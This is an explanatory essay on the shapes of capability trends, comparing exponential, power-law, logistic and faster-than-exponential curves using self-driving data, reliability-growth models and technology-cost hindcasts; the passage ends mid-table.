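# Exponential or slower? The shape of AI capability trends, tested on self-driving data

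## The curves and the measures

AI forecasters often use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements of what AI systems can do and extending it into the future. Engineers used the method on other technologies long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies on subjects from fighter jets to fuel cells and noted that success depends on choosing a suitable curve. That choice is hard when the record is short, because curves that later diverge widely can start out almost alike.

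Self-driving cars impressed people early, but service on any scale took much longer. In 2005 a Stanford University team won a 132-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, run by DARPA, a US military research agency. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. California regulators fully approved driverless taxis in San Francisco only in August 2023. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, passengers in the state travelled less than half a million miles a month in them until mid-2024, but nearly five million by September 2025. A year later Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

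Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have repeatedly improved faster than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, domain experts gave an 8.6% probability to the gold-level performance that AI reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median answer in a survey of 421 forecasters about 2025 came close on four of five AI benchmarks, or standard tests.

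Language models may improve exponentially while self-driving improves slower than exponentially. Or both may improve exponentially, with self-driving taking longer to double, in which case the long wait for self-driving cars is not evidence that progress is levelling off. The contrast may also come partly from the measures, since people tend to judge self-driving by taxis on the street and language models by test scores.

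### Five growth curves

In the formulas below, t is time, y is the quantity of interest and the other letters are constants. Ordinary axes have evenly spaced numbers. On semi-log axes the vertical scale is logarithmic, so equal steps up multiply y by the same factor. On log-log axes both scales are logarithmic.

| Curve | Formula | Ordinary axes | Semi-log axes | Log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
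| Linear | y = a + b·t | Straight line | Rises, then flattens | Straight with slope 1 if a = 0, otherwise curved |
| Power law | y = a·t^k | Bends upward if k is above 1 | Rises, then flattens | Straight line with slope k |
| Exponential | y = a·2^(t/d) | Bends upward ever more steeply | Straight line | Bends upward |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + c·e^(−r·t)) | S-shape | Almost straight, then flat | Bends upward, then goes flat |
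| Faster than exponential | y = c / (T − t)^m | Climbs towards the vertical | Bends upward | Bends upward more sharply still |

These curves differ in how their percentage growth rate changes over time. Under exponential growth the rate is constant, and the constant d is the doubling time. Under a power law the rate is k/t, so a quantity with k = 2 grows by about 20% a year in year 10 and about 10% a year in year 20. Linear growth also slows in percentage terms, because the same yearly gain is a smaller share of a larger total.

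A logistic curve has a ceiling, K. Its relative growth rate is r·(1 − y/K), which stays close to r while y is small and falls to half of r when y reaches half the ceiling. Some forecasters prefer the Gompertz curve, another S-shaped curve, which is steepest at 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve.

In the faster-than-exponential formula, the growth rate is m/(T − t), which rises without limit as the date T approaches. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula can describe only a limited period. This kind of growth is distinguished by a doubling time that keeps shrinking. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives an example from software tasks, where the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

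A single speed-up would look similar to compounding acceleration for a while. If growth moves once from a slow exponential to a faster one, the semi-log plot has two straight segments that meet at a kink, and the doubling time stays constant after it. According to a summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in November 2026 that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If that is a one-off step, the doubling time halves and stays there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

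### Two early points, six futures

Suppose a measure of performance is 1 in year 2 of a project and 4 in year 4. All of the following curves pass through both points. The linear curve is y = 1.5·t − 2, the power law is y = t²/4, and the exponential is y = 2^(t−2), with a doubling time of one year. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The logistic curve appears twice, with different ceilings.

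| Year | Linear | Power law | Logistic, ceiling 20 | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 23 |
| 8 | 10 | 16 | 17 | 41 | 64 | 258 |
| 10 | 13 | 25 | 19 | 75 | 256 | about 12,000 |

In year 6 the highest value is a little over three times the lowest. By year 10 it is about 900 times the lowest, and the accelerating curve reaches infinity two and a half years later. The order of the curves also changes, with the logistic curve with a ceiling of 20 slightly above the power law in year 8 but below it by year 10.

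The two logistic columns show why early data reveal little about a ceiling. In year 6 their values are 11 and 15, a difference that ordinary measurement error could explain, yet one ceiling is five times the other. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own series. The left side of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

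A power law in time needs a starting date, and the forecast depends on which date is used. If the project in the example really began two years earlier, the same two measurements fall in years 4 and 6, the exponent rises from 2 to about 3.4, and the forecast for the last row of the table rises from 25 to 43. The starting date doesn't affect an exponential forecast.

### Slow exponentials, and growth slower than exponential

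Exponential progress can be slow, but people often call progress "slower than exponential" when they mean that it is slow. A tenfold gain always takes 3.32 doublings, which is about 5.5 years with a doubling time of 20 months and about 13 months with a doubling time of 4 months. In one year, a quantity grows by about half at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster rate. Growth at either rate is exponential and gives a straight line on semi-log axes, though the line for the slower rate is much flatter.

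Growth that is slower than exponential can be quick at first. The exponential with the 20-month doubling time takes 5.5 years for every tenfold gain. The power law from the example, y = t²/4, makes its first tenfold gain after year 2 in 4.3 years, but the next takes 13.7 years and the one after that 43 years. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to check whether successive gains of the same proportion take longer and longer.

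A single growth figure cannot show whether a trend is exponential or slower. Waymo gave 50% more rides in California in September 2026 than in September 2025, according to the count in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If that pace held, rides would double about every 20 months. But the same 50% could also be one year on a curve that is flattening.

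A slow exponential can also produce a long wait followed by a seemingly sudden arrival. Suppose a driving system works well enough for a demonstration but must become a thousand times more reliable before a company can remove the driver. That takes about ten doublings, or 16.6 years at 20 months each and 3.3 years at 4 months each. In the slower case, the system is still only half as reliable as required 20 months before it is ready. Observers might have given up on it by year 12, even though its growth rate stays the same throughout.

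### What the measures count

*Miles per disengagement* is the oldest public measure of self-driving. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode because the system failed or the driver took over for safety. Companies testing in California report their counts to the state. The measure has no upper limit. It is a rough measure of capability, and a company can raise it by choosing easier roads.

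*Driverless rides and miles* measure use. They have no mathematical ceiling either, though demand for travel sets a practical one. They depend on permits, fleet size and prices, as well as the quality of the car's driving. Even two measures of use can move in opposite directions. Hubbard found that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California rides fell 3% from the previous quarter while its miles there rose 18%. Most of the extra driving was empty, and 47.9% of all the miles had no rider aboard.

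*Percentage benchmark scores* measure capability, and they cannot pass 100%. The effective ceiling is often lower because some test questions contain errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Epoch AI estimates that the error rate is probably 5 to 10% and that scores saturate at around 90%. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted scores above the theoretical maximum on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. That maximum is about 1.82, where a score of 1 matches a human baseline.

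A ceiling can make steady progress look like stagnation. Suppose a system's success rate on some task rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The first gain is nine percentage points and the second is less than one, so a plot of the success rate flattens. But the average number of attempts per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, which is a straight line on semi-log axes if the steps take equal time. If the success rate p follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially throughout, even as the curve levels off. So a benchmark score that levels off near the top and a mean distance between failures that keeps doubling may describe the same kind of improvement. In driving, the step from 99% to 99.9% matters a great deal, but it is hard to see on a percentage scale.

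The *time horizon* avoids a fixed ceiling. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR estimates it from success rates on software tasks of many lengths. It measures difficulty and does not directly measure how long the AI works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long and followed a similar trend, so on semi-log axes it forms a roughly parallel line below the 50% horizon.

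Errors in the human times can have the same effect. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis with uncertain human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

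The slope still depends on the unit, and a trend that is straight in human minutes may not be straight in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficulty for AI systems rises with the time a task takes humans, and finds almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

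A measure without a ceiling can still run out of test material. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. That November, its staff still described capabilities as harder and harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Language models also have measures of use, such as revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from around $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025. The median forecaster had expected it to reach $16 billion. Time horizons measure language models' capability, while taxi rides measure the use of self-driving cars, so it is fairer to compare time horizons with miles between failures, and revenue with rides.

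### What lies along the horizontal axis

Time horizon charts plot models by release date. Charts of self-driving data can use either calendar time or exposure, which is the cumulative experience behind a result, such as miles driven. The same improvement can produce a differently shaped curve on each axis.

Suppose that miles per failure grow with the square root of the total miles a company has driven, which is a power law with k = 0.5. One company expands its fleet so that its total miles double every year. Its miles per failure then double every two years, so its progress over time is exponential. A second company drives a constant number of miles each year. Its miles per failure double between year 1 and year 4, and again only by year 16. Its progress over time is a power law and looks disappointing, even though it learns as much from each mile as the first company does.

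Money and computing power work in the same way. If a benchmark score gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in training spending, and spending grows tenfold every two years, the score rises in a straight line by 5 points a year. If spending growth then slows to tenfold every four years, the score rises by only 2.5 points a year, even though a given sum still buys the same score. A forecaster who extends the line into future years is therefore assuming that spending will keep growing at the same rate.

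## Why improvement might follow one curve or another

Several theories derive the shape of a technology's progress curve from how the technology improves. Most predict a power law when progress is plotted against exposure or effort. This power law becomes an exponential in calendar time only while exposure or effort grows exponentially.

### Wright's law with growing production

In 1936 Theodore Wright studied the cost of making airplanes and found that it fell by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubled. *Wright's law* is the hypothesis that technologies in general behave this way, so that cost is a power law of cumulative production. *Moore's law*, in its general form, is the hypothesis that cost or performance changes exponentially with calendar time. In 1979 Sahal, a researcher on technological change, pointed out that the first law produces the second if production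 grows exponentially. Let c be the cost of one unit, x cumulative production and t time in years, with the other letters constant:

- Wright's law: c = A·x^(−w)
- Exponential production: x = B·e^(r·t)
- Putting the second line into the first: c = A·B^(−w)·e^(−w·r·t)

Cost therefore falls exponentially at a rate of w·r and halves every 0.69/(w·r) years. The exponent w describes how much a technology gains from experience, and r describes how fast experience builds up.

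Estimates in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) show how much r matters. For solar modules, w was 0.38 and cumulative production grew about 32% a year, so the price halved roughly every 6 years. PVC, a common plastic, had a slightly higher w of 0.41, but its cumulative production grew only 14% a year, and its price took about 11 years to halve.

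The premise of exponential production often holds. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found roughly exponential growth in cumulative production for almost all of 62 technologies. Cumulative totals smooth out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues found that in the magnesium industry, growth in cumulative production varied only a third as much from year to year as growth in annual production. Records this steady seldom show whether cost depends on production or simply on time.

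Sahal's result follows mathematically from its premises, so evidence can only count against the premises. Wright's law is tested most clearly when production stops growing exponentially. If the law is right, costs should then fall more slowly, and with constant production they should follow a power law in time. Lafond and colleagues cite two findings that count against the law. Funk and Magee found large improvements in technologies whose makers had hardly any production experience. Magee and colleagues found exponential cost declines in fields where experience, measured by patents, was not growing exponentially.

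Causation may also run the other way, since a lower price increases sales and therefore production. Self-driving has the same ambiguity, because driving more miles may improve a car's reliability, but cars are also allowed to drive more once they are more reliable.

### Rare failures

Wright's law describes a pattern without explaining it. For reliability, a simple model supplies a reason. Suppose a driving system has many types of fault, numbered from the most common to the rarest, and type i causes failures at a rate of C·i^(−α) per mile. The exponent α must be above 1, or the total failure rate would be infinite. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix each type the first time it causes a failure. The failure rate that remains after T miles follows in four steps:

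1. A fault with rate r causes about r·T failures in T miles if nobody fixes it. Engineers have probably met it if r·T is above 1, and probably have not if r·T is below 1.
2. The borderline type, n, is the one for which C·n^(−α)·T = 1. So n = (C·T)^(1/α).
3. The remaining failure rate is roughly the sum of the rates of all types rarer than n, which is about C·n^(1−α)/(α − 1).
4. Replacing n with (C·T)^(1/α) makes this proportional to T^(−(1−1/α)).

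An exact calculation, which gives each type its probability of still being unmet, changes the constant in front but leaves the exponent alone.

With α = 2, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the miles driven, so doubling reliability takes four times the miles. Suppose the most common fault causes a failure every 1,000 miles. The system then starts out failing about every 600 miles. After 100,000 miles of driving and fixing, it fails about every 11,000 miles. Reaching 22,000 miles between failures takes 400,000 miles of driving in total, and reaching 110,000 takes 10 million. Engineers never run out of faults to fix, but each new fault contributes less to the failure rate than the ones before.

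If the fleet's total miles double every d years, the failure rate halves every d/(1 − 1/α) years. This is Sahal's argument again, with miles in place of production and 1 − 1/α in place of w. The two companies in the earlier example, whose miles per failure grew with the square root of total miles, correspond to α = 2.

The result depends heavily on how common the various faults are. The same calculation for other distributions gives the following, once the system has driven enough miles for the pattern to settle:

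| How common the faults are | Total miles needed to double reliability | Doubling time of reliability if total miles double every year |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | A fixed number of extra miles | Keeps shrinking |
| Each type a fixed fraction as common as the last | 2 times as many | 1 year |
| Power law, α = 3 | 2.8 times as many | 1.5 years |
| Power law, α = 2 | 4 times as many | 2 years |
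| Power law, α = 1.5 | 8 times as many | 3 years |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 64 times as many | 6 years |

An α close to 1 means a *heavy tail*, in which a large share of the total risk comes from a huge number of very rare faults. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has long argued that driving has a heavy tail. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise every million miles and then drive a billion test miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. It meets each of them about ten times, and with luck its engineers fix them all. The second has 100,000 possible surprises, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. It meets about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

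Power-law faults lie between Koopman's two cases. A car that also started at a million miles per failure would reach about 46 million after the same billion miles if α were 2, but only about 3 million if α were 1.2. All of these cars look equally reliable on the first day of testing, so how fast the next improvement will come can't be predicted from a reliability figure alone.

Koopman concluded in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing failures as they occur. The power-law model has no strict ceiling, because reliability keeps rising. But with α = 1.2, a tenfold gain in reliability takes a million times as many miles, which in practice is much the same as a ceiling.

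It is unclear what α is for driving, or whether a power law is the right distribution. Liu and Feng (2022) noted in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the "long-tail challenge" had no rigorous definition and that nobody had analysed its properties.

### Duane's learning curve for reliability

Engineers have measured similar curves in other machines since the 1960s. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964), Duane, an engineer at General Electric, reported that several complex mechanical and electromechanical systems became more reliable at very similar rates during development. Duane divided each system's total test time so far by its number of failures so far. This average time between failures rose in a straight line on log-log axes as testing went on.

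The slope of that line is called the growth slope. It lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in virtually all reliability improvement tests, according to *Duane plots*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards agency. A slope of 0.3 suggests an inexperienced team or a system with many poorly understood failures, and 0.6 is close to the best that engineers achieve. Doubling the time between failures therefore takes about ten times the testing at a slope of 0.3 and about three times at 0.6. If the rare-failure model explains these slopes, α is between about 1.4 and 2.5. The example of α = 2 gives a slope of 0.5, which is within the usual range.

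In 1974 Crow turned Duane's straight line into a statistical model, which AMSAA, the US Army's systems analysis agency, then popularised. In this Crow-AMSAA model, failures arrive at random, but their expected rate falls as a power of the test time. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives the expected number of failures by time t as a·t^b, so the failure rate at time t is a·b·t^(b−1) and the growth slope is 1 − b.

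The current failure rate is lower than the average so far, because the average includes the early failures. In one of NIST's examples, a system failed 8 times in 1,500 hours, or once every 187 hours on average. With a growth slope of 0.437, the model's estimate of the time between failures at the end of the test was 333 hours.

The same averaging can make a Duane plot misleading. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a paper in NASA's archive, describes a simpler process in which a brief group of early failures is followed by a constant failure rate. Suppose a machine fails 10 times in its first 100 hours and once every 100 hours after that. Its average time between failures since the start is 10 hours after 100 hours of operation, 53 hours after 1,000 and 92 hours after 10,000. The average keeps rising although the machine stopped improving after the first 100 hours. An analyst has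 to compare failure rates in separate periods to check for real growth.

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes a model used by the US Department of Defense that also follows individual faults. Each fault causes failures at its own rate until engineers remove it, so reliability improves in steps, as in the derivation above. One version draws the rates from a gamma distribution, which contains far fewer extremely rare faults than a power law. With a very large number of faults, the part of the failure rate that engineers can correct eventually falls in proportion to 1/T, so each doubling of reliability takes only twice the testing. Two models that both remove faults one by one can therefore give quite different forecasts, depending on how many rare, still unseen faults they assume.

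### When fixing faults does not follow the formula

Some departures from the assumptions matter less than others. If a fix works only half the time, engineers encounter the same fault later and try again. The system needs twice as many miles to reach a given reliability, but the slope on log-log axes stays the same.

Faults that engineers cannot fix at all limit improvement more, because they set a minimum failure rate. New faults that keep appearing as roads, vehicles and software change have the same effect. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) discusses both problems. Koopman writes that retraining on a known fault may not remove it, and gives the example of a school district's failed attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions,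 makes bad behaviour harder to correct. Many faults also come from new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should respond differently to a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign than to a construction worker holding a movable one.

Learning can also make the failure rate fall faster than the formula predicts. The derivation assumes that each observed fault needs its own fix, but a driving system trained on more data may learn to handle thousands of situations it has never met.

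A change in driving conditions can hide either effect. The National Research Council gives the example of engineers who test a system in the cold, fix the faults they find and then test it in the heat. The system's measured reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults than before. A driving company that moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre faces the same problem. A company that uses more remote staff may also have fewer failures on the road without having fixed anything in its software.

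The model would be wrong if miles per failure stopped rising while a company kept driving more miles on the same kinds of road and fixing the problems it found. It would also be wrong if reliability kept doubling every year in a fleet whose yearly miles had stopped growing.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, has a more optimistic rule. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called progress in self-driving a "march of nines" and said that "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% is the third.

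If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work w, then after total work W the failure rate is 10^(−W/w). A team that works at a constant rate and needs two years for one nine will need two more for the next. Reliability therefore grows exponentially with effort, which is much faster than a power law.

If a team does the same amount of work each year, reliability improves exponentially in calendar time. If the company doubles its team after each nine, each nine takes half as long as the one before, and progress is faster than exponential. Progress is slower than exponential if investors lose patience and the team shrinks. Karpathy estimated, with some hesitation, that Tesla went through two or three nines in about five years, which would mean reliability doubled every six to nine months.

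Karpathy's rule also fits the long gap between a good demonstration and a good product. Karpathy remembers a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. He expects the same gap in software that people rely on, where one mistake can expose millions of users' private data.

The rule conflicts with the rare-failure model if work means fixing faults. With α = 2, each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last. The number of fixes per nine stays constant only if the frequency of faults falls by a fixed ratio from each fault to the next, as in the second row of the table. Even then, the car has to drive ten times as many miles for each nine as for the last, because the remaining faults are ten times as rare.

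Both could still be right if the work gets more productive over time. A larger fleet finds rare faults sooner, simulators let engineers practise on them easily, and retraining may fix many at once. Constant work per nine would then result from better tools and a growing fleet, and it might end when those gains stop.

Karpathy's claim is hard to test because companies rarely publish how much work they do. An analyst who measures effort by the nines achieved will always find that each nine took the same effort. A proper test needs a separate measure of effort, such as engineering hours or computing power. If the hours or computing power per nine kept rising, the claim would be wrong.

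### Complicated designs

Engineers often cannot improve one part of a machine without disturbing others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how this slows progress. A technology has n components, and its total cost is the sum of theirs. Changing one component also changes the costs of those that depend on it, so each change affects d components in all. In each step, a designer picks a component at random, draws new random costs for all d affected components, and keeps them only if their combined cost falls.

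The case of a single component shows why progress slows. Suppose each attempt to improve it produces a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, an attempt finds a lower cost with probability c, and that lower cost is on average half the current one. The expected reduction per attempt is therefore c²/2. As the cost falls, improvements become both rarer and smaller, and the cost eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.

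With d connected components, the designer has to be lucky with all of them at once, so the chance of success shrinks as c^d and the cost falls as t^(−1/d). In the full model the exponent is 1/(γ·d), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if d is 1, 8 times as many if d is 3 and 64 times as many if d is 6. When γ·d is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, which is typical of real technologies. The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run slope, but a larger number delays the start of the power law.

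In real designs, some components have more connections than others. The component that is hardest to improve dominates the total cost and sets the long-run pace of improvement. If several components are equally hard to improve, their improvements average out and progress is smooth. If one component is harder than the rest, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. An observer might think during a flat period that the technology had reached its limit, or expect further drops just after a sudden one.

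McNerney and colleagues propose calculating the complexity of many technologies and comparing it with how fast each one improved. Researchers could use the tables engineers already make of which components affect which others. If the model is right, more complex designs should have smaller exponents, though nobody has a good way to measure γ separately. McNerney and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption of random search is too pessimistic, because real designers learn from earlier attempts and can redesign the connections between components.

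The model also lets every component become almost free, which does not always happen. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, traced the cost of electricity from American coal plants from 1882 to 2006. The plants' average efficiency rose from under 3% to about 32 to 34%, then stayed there for roughly 50 years, while the price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend. The price of coal therefore limits how far the cost of electricity can fall, however cheap the plants become. Cleaning and parking the cars could similarly limit how far the cost of self-driving falls, even if sensors get cheaper for decades.

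McNerney's power law, like the others, is a function of attempts, not years. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) uses a related idea about connected components to explain progress that is exponential in time. In its model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which can then be combined further. The Wright brothers, for example, drew on cycling, birds' wings and windmill vanes to work out how to control an airplane. The stock of ideas grows exponentially as long as science keeps supplying new basic ones. Connections between components affect only how fast each technology benefits, which helps to explain why yearly improvement ranges from 3% to 65% across measured technologies. In both models, complexity slows progress, but they predict different curves because only Basnet and Magee's includes a growing supply of ideas.

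### One S-curve after another

An exponential trend may also consist of several S-curves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, by which time another method has taken over. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* discusses this view of progress in computer chips. It also notes that the doubling time for the number of components per chip lengthened from one year to 18 months and later to two years.

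Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply the idea to language models and prove a theorem about it. They assume that capability is the product of k logistic curves, each with a ceiling of 1, which reach their midpoints one after another at equal intervals s. The theorem covers three periods:

- Until one interval before the first midpoint, capability stays within a factor of five of an exponential with growth rate k.
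- From then until the last midpoint, it is roughly exp(−(s/2)·(k − x/s)²), where x is the time since the period began.
- After the last midpoint, it is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

In the middle period the growth rate is k − x/s, which falls steadily from k to zero. The reason is that every curve that has not yet levelled off contributes equally to growth, and one after another they stop. With four curves that would each double every year on their own, the pattern is as follows:

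| Curves that have levelled off | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16-fold | 3 months |
| 1 | 8-fold | 4 months |
| 2 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| 3 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| 4 | None | None |

Ge and colleagues describe the middle period as exponential growth with a shrinking base. A shrinking base means that the growth rate keeps falling, so progress is slower than exponential long before it levels off. The theorem therefore does not show that successive S-curves add up to a steady exponential.

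A small change to the model does give that result. In the theorem, all the technologies grow from the start, including those that mature last. In the version that Ge and colleagues fit to data, capability is proportional to b·(1 + g·r), where b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its trained reasoning and g is a constant. Before reasoning is developed, r is zero and capability depends only on the base model. As reasoning matures, it multiplies capability by up to 1 + g. If a new technology of this kind arrived every few years and each multiplied capability by the same factor, the trend would be exponential, apart from some ripples, for as long as new technologies kept arriving on time.

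Under this view, the past curve is little help in predicting when progress will end, because that depends on breakthroughs that have not happened yet. Ge and colleagues argue that base models improved exponentially before 2023 and then slowed because further scaling was expensive, while reasoning kept overall progress going. They leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning will follow.

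This argument depends on the technologies multiplying each other's effects, an assumption that the paper says still needs a lot of work to validate. One way to test it would be to give weak and strong base models the same reasoning training. If the training multiplies the time horizon by a similar factor each time, the assumption holds up. If it adds a similar number of minutes instead, a regular supply of equally large breakthroughs would produce only linear growth.

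## Tests of curve shapes on past technologies

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, because a formula with enough adjustable constants can follow both the real trend and random ups and downs. Researchers therefore test curves with *hindcasts*, in which they fit a curve to the years before a cut-off and compare its forecast with what happened afterwards. A single series allows only a few such tests, so the most informative studies combine dozens of technologies.

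### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on their 62 technologies, which included chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For each technology, they had the inflation-adjusted unit cost and the number of units produced for 10 to 39 consecutive years. In the table, c is unit cost, t is time in years, q is the current year's production, x is cumulative production, and the other letters are constants.

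| Law | Formula | Cost depends on | Result in the hindcasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | c = B·x^(−w) | Cumulative production | Best |
| Wright, lagged | c = B·(x − q)^(−w) | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | c = B·e^(−m·t) | Time | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | c = B·q^(−s) | Current production | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | c = B·q^(−s)·(x − q)^(−w) | Current and cumulative production | Worst at long range |
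| Nordhaus | c = B·e^(−m·t)·x^(−w) | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

Nagy and colleagues treated each year of a series in turn as the present, fitted every formula to the earlier years, and forecast the cost in every later year. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so predicting twice the true cost counts the same as predicting half of it. After they dropped Nordhaus's formula, the other five gave 37,745 forecast errors.

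These errors grew with the horizon, which is the number of years between making a forecast and checking it. The square root of the error's size rose in a roughly straight line:

√|error| = a + b·(years ahead)

For all five formulas, a was between 0.16 and 0.19 and b was between 0.024 and 0.028. With base-10 logarithms and mid-range values of both constants, a typical forecast is wrong by about 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after 10 years and a factor of 3 after 20. After 20 years, a formula with the lowest value of both constants would be wrong by a factor of 2.6, and one with the highest value of both by a factor of 3.7. No formula had the highest value of both, so the actual differences between the formulas are smaller.

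The only difference between Wright's law and Moore's law that was even borderline statistically significant was in how fast their errors grew with the forecast horizon. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast with any of the formulas.

Nordhaus's formula shows why a good fit is weak evidence that a formula will forecast well. It has separate terms for time and production, and it matched past costs well. But time and production usually rise together, so a short series contains little information about how much each affects cost. A small change in the data can shift these estimates and completely change the forecast. Nagy and colleagues suspect that overfitting also explains the poor long-range results of the formula from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which has one more constant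 than Wright's.

In Goddard's formula, cost depends on how much is produced in the current year, not on past experience. Its long-range forecasts were not much worse than those of the other formulas, so economies of scale may account for much of the cost decline that people attribute to learning.

None of the six formulas describes a cost whose decline slows over time regardless of production. The study compared Moore's law only with formulas based on production, and because production mostly grew exponentially, these formulas also predicted roughly exponential declines. The study therefore supports exponential forecasts of cost over one or two decades, with the errors given above, but it doesn't show that an exponential forecasts better than a curve that gradually flattens.

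### How wrong an exponential forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the error that a forecaster should expect. They began by replacing the usual trend line with a *geometric random walk with drift*. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average change per year. The shock, n, is random, with mean zero and standard deviation K. Because y is a logarithm, a step of a given size changes the cost by the same percentage at any level, which is why the walk is called geometric.

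Suppose a factory fire raises a product's price by 10%. A forecaster using a trend line expects the price to return to the line, while one using a random walk expects future changes to start from the new price, so shocks accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the average of the last m yearly changes to the latest value of y. That average equals the latest value minus the value m years earlier, divided by m. The values in between cancel out, so one unusual year at either end can skew the whole forecast.

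The expected error follows in four steps:

1. Each yearly change has a variance of K², so the average of m changes has a variance of K²/m.
2. The forecaster multiplies this average by τ, which turns the variance into K²·τ²/m.
3. During the forecast period, τ new shocks add a variance of K²·τ.
4. Past and future shocks are independent, so the expected squared error is their sum, K²·(τ + τ²/m).

The forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same m changes. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is then

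(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond mostly used m = 5, or five yearly changes, which requires six years of data. The multiplier at the front is then 4/2 = 2. The last column of the table gives a typical error (one standard deviation) for a technology whose K is known to be 0.1.

| Years ahead (τ) | Future shocks (τ) | Estimated trend (τ²/5) | Sum | Sum × 2, if K is estimated | Typical error if K = 0.1 |
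|---|---|---|---|---|---|
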